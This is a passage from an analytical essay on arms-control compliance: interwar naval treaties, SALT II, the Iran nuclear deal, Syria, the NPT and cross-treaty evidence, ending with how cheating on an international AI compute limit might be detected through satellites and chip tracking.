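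The treaty also capped battleships at 35,000 tons, unless an outsider built larger ones. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger ships, and Japan declined to answer. They treated the refusal as enough reason to raise the limit, and in June they agreed on 45,000 tons. Without information from Japan, they had set the new limit far too low to match the *Yamato*, which was already under construction and displaced about 64,000 tons.

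In the formula, an escalator clause lowers a, the disadvantage of facing the outsider while bound by the treaty, without giving up c. It can spare members a choice between the treaty and their security. But the limits keep rising if the outsider keeps building. By 1938 the second London treaty was restraining its members much less than they had intended. Japan did cause this escalation, as the size of the *Yamato* later proved.

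### Treaties that outlasted outsiders' growth

Some treaties have survived without any such clause. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China stayed out. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. None of the three original parties left. They could still develop new weapons by testing underground, so the treaty hardly limited how they could respond to China, which means that a and b in the formula were almost equal.

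The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a harder test, because it forbids most of its members from having nuclear weapons at all. India and Pakistan, which never joined, both tested weapons in 1998, and no member left in response. Japan and South Korea have stayed in even though North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, has since tested nuclear weapons and missiles that can reach both countries. Both have the industry to build a bomb, but leaving would put at risk their alliances with the United States, which promises to defend them with its own nuclear weapons. Like underground testing for the nuclear powers, these alliances give them a way to respond to an outsider's weapons without breaking the treaty. If they stopped trusting the American promise, they would have a much stronger reason to leave, even if North Korea's arsenal stayed the same.

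## What happens after a violation is discovered?

When Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, most of the American debate on arms control was about how to catch violators. He pointed out that a government thinking of cheating also considers how the other parties will respond if they catch it. A high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (Iklé, quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

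Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones and would be hard to keep up, since they might endanger the injured state's other policies. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative response returns both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than that, for example through a large arms build-up.

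He doubted that restorative responses would deter anyone, and summed up the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the repeated game, whether they deter depends on how much the treaty is worth to the cheater. With the earlier invented payoffs (3 for complying, 5 for cheating without a response, 1 once everyone arms), cheating is better than complying only if the chance of a response is below 50 per cent. A state that was certain to be caught would still cheat if it put that chance at 40 per cent, because its average payoff from cheating would be 3.4, compared with 3 for complying.

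If the treaty is worth no more to a state than an arms race, complying also gives it a payoff of 1, and cheating is the better choice whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. Iklé's remark fits this state. A punitive response that reduced its payoff to 0 would deter it only if the response was more than 80 per cent likely. Punishing a violation also hurts the injured state, which Iklé said must accept both a greater defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race.

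### Why a government may prefer not to see

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, draws on Iklé to argue that elected leaders avoid accusing another state of cheating on a treaty because they may then have to ask for more defence spending and admit that their agreement failed.

Her best example is Britain's misjudgment of German warships. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, the limit it had accepted, but the ship displaced 41,700. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* displaced 14,475 tons instead of 10,000. The Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence service's estimates of the *Bismarck*. Its director of plans, Thomas Phillips, wrote that the main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". Phillips had helped negotiate the naval agreement with Germany, so he had a personal reason to believe in it. The British learned how large the error was only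 after they had sunk the *Bismarck* and questioned the survivors.

Governments can also err by making accusations that don't convince others. Roberts notes that many allies came to distrust American evidence because the Reagan administration failed to persuade others of its "yellow rain" charges. He adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish a violator.

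### From a quiet word to withdrawal

The table lists the main responses, starting with the mildest.

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | British and American protest over Soviet germ weapons, 1990 | Denials, then visits at which Soviet officials lied |
| Public accusation | American reports on Soviet compliance with SALT II, from 1984 | The Soviet Union rejected the charges |
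| Linkage to other talks | American refusal to sign START while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood | The Soviet Union demolished the radar |
| Sanctions | United Nations sanctions on Iran, from 2006 | Iran accepted limits in 2015 |
| Matching the violation | American forces exceed a SALT II limit, 1986 | Talks on new treaties continued |
| Withdrawal | American exit from the INF Treaty, 2019 | Russia kept its missile, now legally |

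Governments rarely choose only one of these options. In the 1980s the United States tried most of them over a single agreement.

### SALT II

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited their long-range missiles and bombers, but the Senate never ratified it. In 1982 President Reagan decided not to undercut the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed "equal restraint", according to his statement in the Reagan Library (1986).

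The main American charges concerned the SS-25 missile and encrypted test data. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already named the SS-24 as its one new type. It called the SS-25 a permitted modernisation of an older missile, the SS-13. The United States said the SS-25 differed too much from the SS-13 and was therefore a second new type. The treaty also banned encrypting the radio signals from test flights if this impeded verification. Soviet encryption made the argument over the SS-25 harder to settle, because those signals helped outsiders work out a missile's weight and performance.

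A third dispute was over numbers. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* claimed that the Soviet Union was at least 250 over the ceiling of 2,250 missiles and bombers. But the treaty never entered into force, so the Soviet Union never had to come down to 2,250. American officials instead used a limit of 2,504, the number it had when it signed, and thought it was slightly over. Whether it was over depended on whether to count some old bombers that the Soviet Union said it had turned into tankers. One American official called his government's compliance report a "political document" that did not give a balanced picture, according to a December 1985 news story in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

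In June 1985 Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations but kept the United States within the treaty's limits by retiring an older submarine with multiple-warhead missiles to make room for a new one. He also told the Pentagon to study "proportionate responses". Moscow replied that Washington was gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

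On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than on SALT standards. Soviet noncompliance was the "primary reason", he wrote in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. He still retired two more submarines, which kept the United States in "technical compliance" for some months, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. That November the United States put cruise missiles on one more bomber than the treaty allowed.

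The Soviet Union kept the SS-25 after the decision, and negotiations continued. Two days after the announcement, Moscow suggested conditional cuts of 50 per cent in both sides' long-range weapons, according to a June report in the Los Angeles Times. In July the United States offered a special meeting of the consultative commission, where it would answer questions about the decision and expected the Soviet Union to discuss its violations (announced by Djerejian, 1986, in *Soviet and United States Compliance with Arms Control Agreements*). The two countries signed the INF Treaty the next year.

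Reagan gave up little by dropping SALT II, which would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had ratified it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a state abandons a treaty it values.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride.

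The Iran nuclear deal had an unusual penalty, known as "snapback". If another party complained to the Security Council of serious non-performance, the old United Nations sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's friends could not block the sanctions. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a permanent member can use its veto to protect an accused state. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, praise snapback because it let the other parties punish Iran without leaving the deal themselves.

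The United States was the first to abandon the Iran nuclear deal. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that the deal left out issues such as Iran's missiles and that its restrictions had expiry dates. The deal had no exit clause, but it allowed Iran to treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

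Iran complied for another year while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. It then broke the limits openly and in stages. In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram limit and then the 3.67 per cent limit, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe limits on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 it cut back the inspectors' access, and in April it began enriching to 60 per cent. Iran said it could reverse these steps if it got the promised relief. The steps resembled the proportionate responses that Reagan had asked the Pentagon to study, except that Iran was responding to the US withdrawal rather than to a hidden violation.

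By leaving, the United States also lost its claim to the snapback. When it tried to use the snapback in August 2020, most of the Security Council replied that a state outside the deal could not. Britain, France and Germany kept the right but did not use it for years, because doing so would probably destroy what remained of the deal. They finally triggered it on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the right expired, and the sanctions returned a month later. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran had restricted inspections further. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. On 18 October Iran declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the deal's restrictions.

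The snapback worked as a legal device but did not bring Iran back into compliance. It restored all the old sanctions at once, so the European governments had no small penalty to use in 2019, when Iran's breaches were small. This is one reason to consider graduated penalties in an AI agreement. By 2025 Iran had also lived under American sanctions for seven years, so it had less to lose from more of them. The American exit had shown that Iran could be punished even if it complied. In the game, this lowers c, the reward for complying, and no threat against cheating works well once c is low enough.

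### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the threat of force. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to strike. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria became a party that October and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried the last of them away in June 2014.

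Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving them. The government also found a substitute in chlorine, which is legal to own because industry and water treatment plants need it, but which the convention forbids using as a weapon. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), three senior American officials accused the Syrian government of chlorine attacks in May 2015. Syria used sarin again in April 2017 and launched another major chemical attack in April 2018.

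Other states responded to these attacks in several ways:

- The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017. It struck again with Britain and France a year later.
- In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW. Members of the convention then gave the OPCW its own power to name those responsible for attacks.
- In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

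The 2017 strike in Syria did not prevent the 2018 chemical attack. No attack on that scale is known to have followed the second round of strikes, but by then the government was winning the war and had less use for chemical weapons. A full account of the programme became possible only after Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the inspectors back.

The threat of attack in 2013 led Assad to give up most of a large chemical arsenal, which was more than any later punishment achieved. The threat worked partly because giving up the declared stockpile let him avoid an attack while keeping his government and, as it turned out, some ability to use chemical weapons.

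### Does a tolerated violation lead to more?

Egel and Vaynman argue that cheating often does not end cooperation. They write that Soviet violations did not cause SALT II or the ABM Treaty to collapse, and that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty and START while the violations were unresolved. Other states also did not rush to copy Syria's chemical attacks or North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

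They add that a treaty can be worth keeping even when the other side breaks some of its terms. Their example is the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but images from the flights helped it respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014 because it could show them to allies without revealing its intelligence sources. The United States gave up this source of images when it left the treaty in 2020, citing Russian violations.

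Their claim about SALT II is too strong, since Reagan stopped observing its limits and named Soviet noncompliance as the main reason. In a 2021 paper for CSBA, a defence research institute, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman also argued that the Soviet Union had to correct its violations, such as the Krasnoyarsk radar, before the agreements of the late Cold War could succeed. This is true of START, which the United States had said it would not sign until the two sides resolved the radar dispute, but not of the INF Treaty, which Reagan signed almost two years before the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar.

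The opposing argument is that states learn from violations that go unpunished. Dodge quotes the historian Barton Whaley, who wrote that Germany's perception of Allied impotence between the wars was "a spur to ever more audacious infractions". She also notes that Russia expanded its work on the banned missile after the United States publicly accused it in 2014. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) goes further and says that the Soviet Union sought an advantage by exploiting the American habit of complying.

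The most systematic evidence for this side comes from Koch and colleagues, who studied Germany after 1919, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea from 1992 to 2009. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation corrected. In the other three, the violator usually cared more about its weapons than the other states cared about enforcement. North Korea went through a cycle of provocations and American concessions. The United States offered more concessions after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, and North Korea tested again in 2009.

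Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only cases of noncompliance, which cannot show how often fear of a response prevented cheating. Like Dodge and Trachtenberg, they published with the National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute that has long been sceptical of arms control. But Roberts, who is more sympathetic to treaties, also found few examples of restored compliance without a change of regime.

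Much of the disagreement disappears if we consider the violator separately from other states. Egel and Vaynman are mostly right about the other states. Roberts warned in 2001 that failure in both Iraq and North Korea might unravel the treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. North Korea did get nuclear weapons, but the treaties have survived. Most states seem to decide whether to arm based on their own enemies and allies, not on whether a distant government went unpunished for cheating.

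The violators' own later behavior fits the opposing view better. Germany, North Korea, Syria and Russia all continued or went further after weak responses. The weak responses may not have been the cause, because a government determined to arm might have continued anyway, and Syria did so even after a military strike. It also does not follow that the injured state should leave the agreement. Withdrawal did not eliminate the Russian missile, and the American exit from the Iran deal removed limits that Iran was observing.

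Pressure worked best when the violator could still gain something by backing down. The Soviet Union wanted START and the survival of the ABM Treaty more than it wanted the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Assad wanted to avoid an American attack. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal because the other governments were prepared to lift them. Iklé was right that a violator considers the response before it cheats, but once caught, it must also believe that the pressure will stop if it complies.

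## What predicts compliance or defection across treaties?

The disputes described so far are few and famous, and some of the motives behind them were peculiar to their time. Studies that compare many agreements could show which motives matter more generally, but most explain why states sign treaties or how they design them, and few measure whether states comply. Kuhn (2022) noted that researchers know little about what makes arms control institutions resilient.

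### Who signs, and who ratifies?

In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 written arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her list includes terms that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, such as the Treaty of Versailles. She uses the list and case studies of the superpowers, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt to examine when adversaries sign agreements and how much monitoring they accept.

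She argues that states sign when political upheaval makes one side less certain whether the other would cheat. A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will not sign anything. If it is 90 per cent sure the rival would not cheat, it hardly needs a treaty, because an informal understanding takes less effort. New leaders or unrest in the rival state can move either estimate towards 50 per cent. The suspicious state may then risk a treaty with intrusive inspections, while the trusting one hedges by putting the understanding in writing, with light monitoring.

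Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In September 1987, American officials met President Reagan in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to limit arms. Soviet advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. Three months later, the two governments signed the treaty, which included unusually intrusive inspections.

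Vaynman's theory covers signing and monitoring, not what states do afterwards. A treaty that political change made possible may also be at risk when politics changes again, as happened in Japan, but that claim needs its own evidence. Vaynman defines political volatility broadly, as any significant change that raises the possibility of a new foreign policy, so a researcher who already knows that a treaty was signed could often find an earlier change that fits.

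The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a smaller database, of 128 agreements. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used it to study states that sign a treaty but never ratify it. They tested whether the gap between signatures and ratifications was larger for treaties with more verification mechanisms, procedures for compliance and disputes, or many parties instead of two. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap, and if anything it was slightly smaller for treaties with more verification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics is the cause, citing, for example, the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the American Senate.

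This work came out of a two-day research event and is best read as a first look at the data. A few agreements account for most of the gap. One is the Iran nuclear deal, whose gap is 100 per cent because its negotiators designed it to avoid ratification. The number of verification mechanisms is also a crude measure of how intrusive they are. More importantly, ratification is a poor guide to restraint. The United States never ratified SALT II but kept to its limits until 1986, whereas the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and was violating it on the day it took effect.

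### Does the technology matter?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare weapons instead of treaties. They list 24 technologies states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They split some into periods because the technology changed, which gives 29 episodes, and rate each episode high or low on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on physical properties, how states develop and deploy the technology, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in civilian industry and other military activity. Inspecting a deeply embedded technology exposes unrelated secrets.

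The episodes fall into four groups:

- Long-range missiles after 1970 and early satellites were easy to distinguish and had few uses. States reached agreements without much difficulty over monitoring.
- Six episodes involved technologies that were hard to distinguish but had few military uses, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached agreements in three of them, by accepting intrusive inspections or limiting only what they could observe.
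- Sixteen involved technologies that were easy to distinguish but widely used, such as warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States often reached agreements, and relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections.
- Five involved technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widely used: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention.

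Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases where states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but those inspections would expose secrets that states must protect.

Space weapons became harder to limit by treaty during the Cold War as they became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft. In the 1960s, American intelligence thought it would be very hard to hide a bomb in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without any inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as an anti-satellite weapon, and the United States struggled to prove that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The two governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty in the same years, so hostility alone cannot explain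 the failure.

Vaynman and Volpe's account of long-range missiles is harder to test. Coe and Vaynman had argued that satellites removed the need for the inspections the United States demanded in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, and that the problem then was that missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and sites. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets were not. Both explanations are plausible, and because satellites and rockets changed in the same decade, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

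The study measures obstacles to agreement rather than compliance, and the same two researchers rated the technologies and interpreted the negotiations. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their prediction because it had no working verification. Their prediction is hard to refute if they can treat any treaty in the dead zone as flawed. Still, the Convention is the only treaty that states signed in the dead zone, and the Soviet Union violated it on a larger scale than any other.

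They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too. But their argument concerns limits on military uses, which inspectors would have to tell apart from civilian ones, and their list of technologies leaves out components such as microprocessors. Their work therefore does not directly test a cap on all large training runs, civilian or military.

### Which bans have lasted?

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) is the broadest survey of outcomes. Its table has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions ban of 2008. Scharre and Lamberth count a measure as successful if it restrained what states did. By their descriptions, 25 of the 44 were wholly or generally successful, 4 had mixed results, 12 failed or did not last, and 3 have unknown outcomes.

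They explain the pattern with two criteria, desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, danger to civilians and the risk of destabilising a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check on each other, and how many states have to agree. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons but also more useful, and states have given up only chemical weapons on a large scale.

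States followed clear rules more often than complicated ones. Rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not others mostly failed, including those on submarine warfare, the bombing of cities and, in 1980, land mines. The complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997 was much more successful. Legal status made little difference, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. Fear of retaliation mattered more. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

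Across the entries, success also depended heavily on what states gave up. All four bans on placing weapons where hardly anyone wanted them (Antarctica, the moon, the seabed and, for weapons of mass destruction, outer space) succeeded. Five entries cover peacetime limits on forces that major powers relied on or wanted: navies, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, long-range nuclear weapons, and conventional forces in Europe. Scharre and Lamberth describe four of these as short-lived or collapsed. They describe the fifth, the limits on long-range nuclear weapons, as successful, but the last of those limits expired in February 2026. An agreement to slow AI would resemble these five more than the ban on weapons in Antarctica.

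Some of the labels are generous. The Biological Weapons Convention is listed as "generally successful, with some exceptions", although the main exception was one of the convention's three depositaries. A promise to keep weapons off the moon also did not really restrain a state that never wanted them there. The two authors drew their criteria from the same history they use to illustrate them, so the survey suggests explanations but does not test them.

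### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty change behaviour?

Statisticians have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) more than any other arms treaty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of thirteen statistical studies found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

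The most careful attempt is a 2016 article by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then compared members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures. In a given year, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

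This is a large effect, and CSIS calls it the most credible statistical answer so far. But two countries that look alike in the data may differ in how much their leaders want a bomb, and leaders who want one have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Another problem is that few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a result.

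Only North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in its first fifty years, and no country managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Scharre and Lamberth note that when the treaty began, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, and there are now nine. American and Soviet pressure on their allies must account for some of the difference.

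### The cases side by side

The table compares ten defections with four cases of compliance, using the same variables for each. "Military value" means value to the state in the first column. "New leaders" means that people who rejected their predecessors' policy on the treaty had come to power in the three years before the defection. The entries are judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them.

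| State and banned item | Military value | Visible from outside? | Inspection rights | Content with the terms? | New leaders? | Non-parties arming? | Form of defection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Doubtful | Hardly | None | Yes | No | No | Secret violation | Russia admitted it in 1992; treaty survives |
| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk radar | Low | Yes | None | Yes | No | No | Violation with a cover story | Radar demolished; treaty lasted until 2002 |
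| Russia, 9M729 missile | Moderate | Partly | Ended in 2001 | No | No | Yes | Secret violation | Treaty ended; Russia kept the missile |
| Syria, chemical weapons | Moderate | Use, not stocks | Yes | No, joined under threat | No | No | Secret violation | Full account only after Assad fell |
| Japan, battleships | High | Yes | None | No | Yes | No | Withdrawal | Treaty ended for all; building race |
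| United States, missile defences | High | Yes | None | No | Yes | Yes | Withdrawal | Treaty ended |
| United States, intermediate-range missiles | Moderate | Partly | Ended in 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Withdrawal | Treaty ended |
| United States, Iran deal (sanctions) | Not applicable | Yes | Of Iran only | No | Yes | No | Withdrawal | Iran broke the limits from 2019 |
| Iran, enriched uranium | High | With inspectors | Yes | Not after 2018 | No | No | Open violation | UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
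| Five European states, land mines | Moderate | Hardly | None | Not after 2022 | No | Threat grew, stocks did not | Withdrawal | Most members stayed |
| United States, Britain and Soviet Union, atmospheric nuclear tests | Low | Yes | None | Yes | Several times | Yes | None | Original parties stayed |
| United States and Soviet Union, nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Yes, in 1967 | None in orbit | Yes | Several times | No | None | No proven breach |
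| Japan and South Korea, nuclear weapons | High | With inspectors | Yes | Mostly | Several times | Yes | None | Neither built a bomb |
| United States, long-range warheads (New START) | High | Partly | Until 2020 | At first | Several times | Yes | None | Kept limits until the treaty expired |

*For the four cases without a defection, "several times" means that governments changed during the life of the treaty.*

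A change of leaders best distinguishes open withdrawal from secret violation. Japan's withdrawal and all three American ones came soon after people hostile to the treaty took power, while none of the four secret or disguised violations did. New leaders can blame a bad treaty on their predecessors and leave it with little political damage. A hidden programme needs years of steady funding and silence, which are easier to arrange when the same people stay in charge. But the pattern rests on only four withdrawals, three of them American and two by the same president. A change of leaders is also not necessary for withdrawal, since the five countries that left the mine ban did so with broad support across their parliaments.

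States that left openly were always unhappy with the terms. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty even though it was content with the terms of both, and it wanted the other side to stay bound by them. Russia is an intermediate case, because it disliked the INF Treaty and considered leaving, but stayed and cheated.

Every state that violated a treaty in secret or behind a cover story had something legal that its violation could be mistaken for. The Soviet Union had vaccine plants and satellite tracking, Russia had naval missiles and a permitted army missile, and Syria had industrial chlorine. Japan had no legal ship that an extra battleship could have passed for. This resembles the distinguishability that Vaynman and Volpe measure, except that they compare military with civilian uses. The 9M729 was plainly military, but it escaped notice because it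 resembled other missiles. To predict cheating, one should therefore ask how easily an observer can tell banned items from permitted ones.

A state's ability to cheat secretly also depends on its form of government. The INF Treaty banned the same missiles for the United States and Russia, and neither faced inspections, but Russia cheated while the United States withdrew. The Soviet Union, Russia and Syria, which hid or disguised their violations, all had closed governments. A large illegal missile programme would have been hard to hide from the American Congress and press. Democracies have still broken limits in small ways, as the United States did with its overweight aircraft carriers.

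Inspection rights seem to push states towards defecting openly rather than in secret. Iran broke its limits in announced steps while inspectors were watching. CSIS points out that a government that comes to regret joining the NPT would reveal its plans by expelling the inspectors. The exception is Syria, which cheated despite inspectors, who found gaps in its declaration but could not force it to fill them.

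Neither a weapon's military value nor the growth of arsenals outside the treaty distinguishes cheating from leaving. States cheated over a radar of little value and left over battleships of great value, but they also kept promises about nuclear weapons, which are more valuable than either. China's arsenal grew while the United States observed New START, and North Korea's grew while Japan and South Korea stayed in the NPT. Both variables may matter when a treaty leaves a state no other way to defend itself, but the table does not measure whether a treaty did so.

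### What is missing from the evidence

As Downs and colleagues argued, a good record of compliance may reflect which treaties states choose to join more than what the treaties do. CSIS describes three types of NPT member. One never wanted nuclear weapons, another wanted them but joined because of pressure or rewards, and a third joined under leaders whose successors regret it. The treaty restrains only the last two, but all three look the same in the data while they comply.

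A treaty can have high compliance even if it changes few members' behaviour. If 80 of 100 members never wanted the weapon and the treaty stops 10 of the other 20, compliance is 90 per cent, but the treaty has changed the behaviour of only 10 members. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, for example, which helped make the ban clear and compliance with it high. The better evidence that treaties can restrain states comes from promises that required states to give something up, such as New START and the renunciation of nuclear weapons by Japan and South Korea.

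Famous failures get too much attention. Ten of the fourteen rows in the table are defections, whereas Scharre and Lamberth judged more than half of the 44 attempts they studied successful. Studying only failures also makes common conditions look like causes. For example, a change of president preceded US withdrawal from both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty. But six presidents inherited the ABM Treaty and five inherited the INF Treaty, and only the last in each group withdrew, so nine of these eleven changes of president did not lead to withdrawal.

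Researchers can count only the violations that have been discovered. This makes cheating look rarer than it is and can also mislead them about its causes. Suppose states secretly break 20 of 100 treaties on visible weapons and 20 of 100 on weapons that are easy to hide. If other governments discover 90 per cent of the visible violations and 30 per cent of the hidden ones, the record will contain 18 of the first kind and 6 of the second. A researcher would conclude that states are three times as likely to cheat on visible weapons, although the true rates are equal. Treaties with good inspectors can likewise appear to be broken more often, because more of their violations are discovered.

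The effect on real studies could be large. Anyone coding compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1988 would have had a disputed anthrax outbreak and an American accusation as evidence, but no witness from inside the Soviet programme. The estimate for the NPT has a similar weakness. Members have more reason than non-members to hide a weapons programme, because a non-member does not violate the treaty by having one. Some of the difference that Fuhrmann and Lupu found may therefore come from how well the two groups hid their programmes.

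## Could cheating on an AI limit be detected in time?

AI systems improve through more compute, better algorithms and better data. If an agreement capped only compute, developers could still make progress with the other two, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover all three. A large data centre is hard to hide, as the Krasnoyarsk radar was, but research on algorithms can be as inconspicuous as Biopreparat's germ laboratories.

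### What could inspectors see?

Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which need a large building, cooling and a great deal of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, and its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. The paper cites a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

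The supply of chips is also unusually easy to watch. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at these few companies could account for nearly every new chip. Existing chips are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave roughly a million untraced, so they cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

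Research on algorithms leaves fewer traces. Scher cites an estimate that developers found about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. But researchers need larger experiments to confirm many of their ideas, because some that work on a small scale fail on a bigger one. Few people can do this work, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

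A defector exposed the Soviet germ programme. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, so a secret project could have a small human staff, with fewer people who might defect. But intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than intensive monitoring of people.

Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or process data for an intelligence agency, so they are deeply integrated, in Vaynman and Volpe's sense, with activities that states keep secret. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with military AI, where arms control has no established way to confirm how a model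 will behave. A cap on compute avoids part of the problem because it applies to civilian and military training alike, so inspectors would need to know only whether a large training run was under way, not what the model was for.

### How long does a training run take?

If a state starts a banned training run, the other states have until it finishes to stop the new model from existing. The length of the run is

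time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

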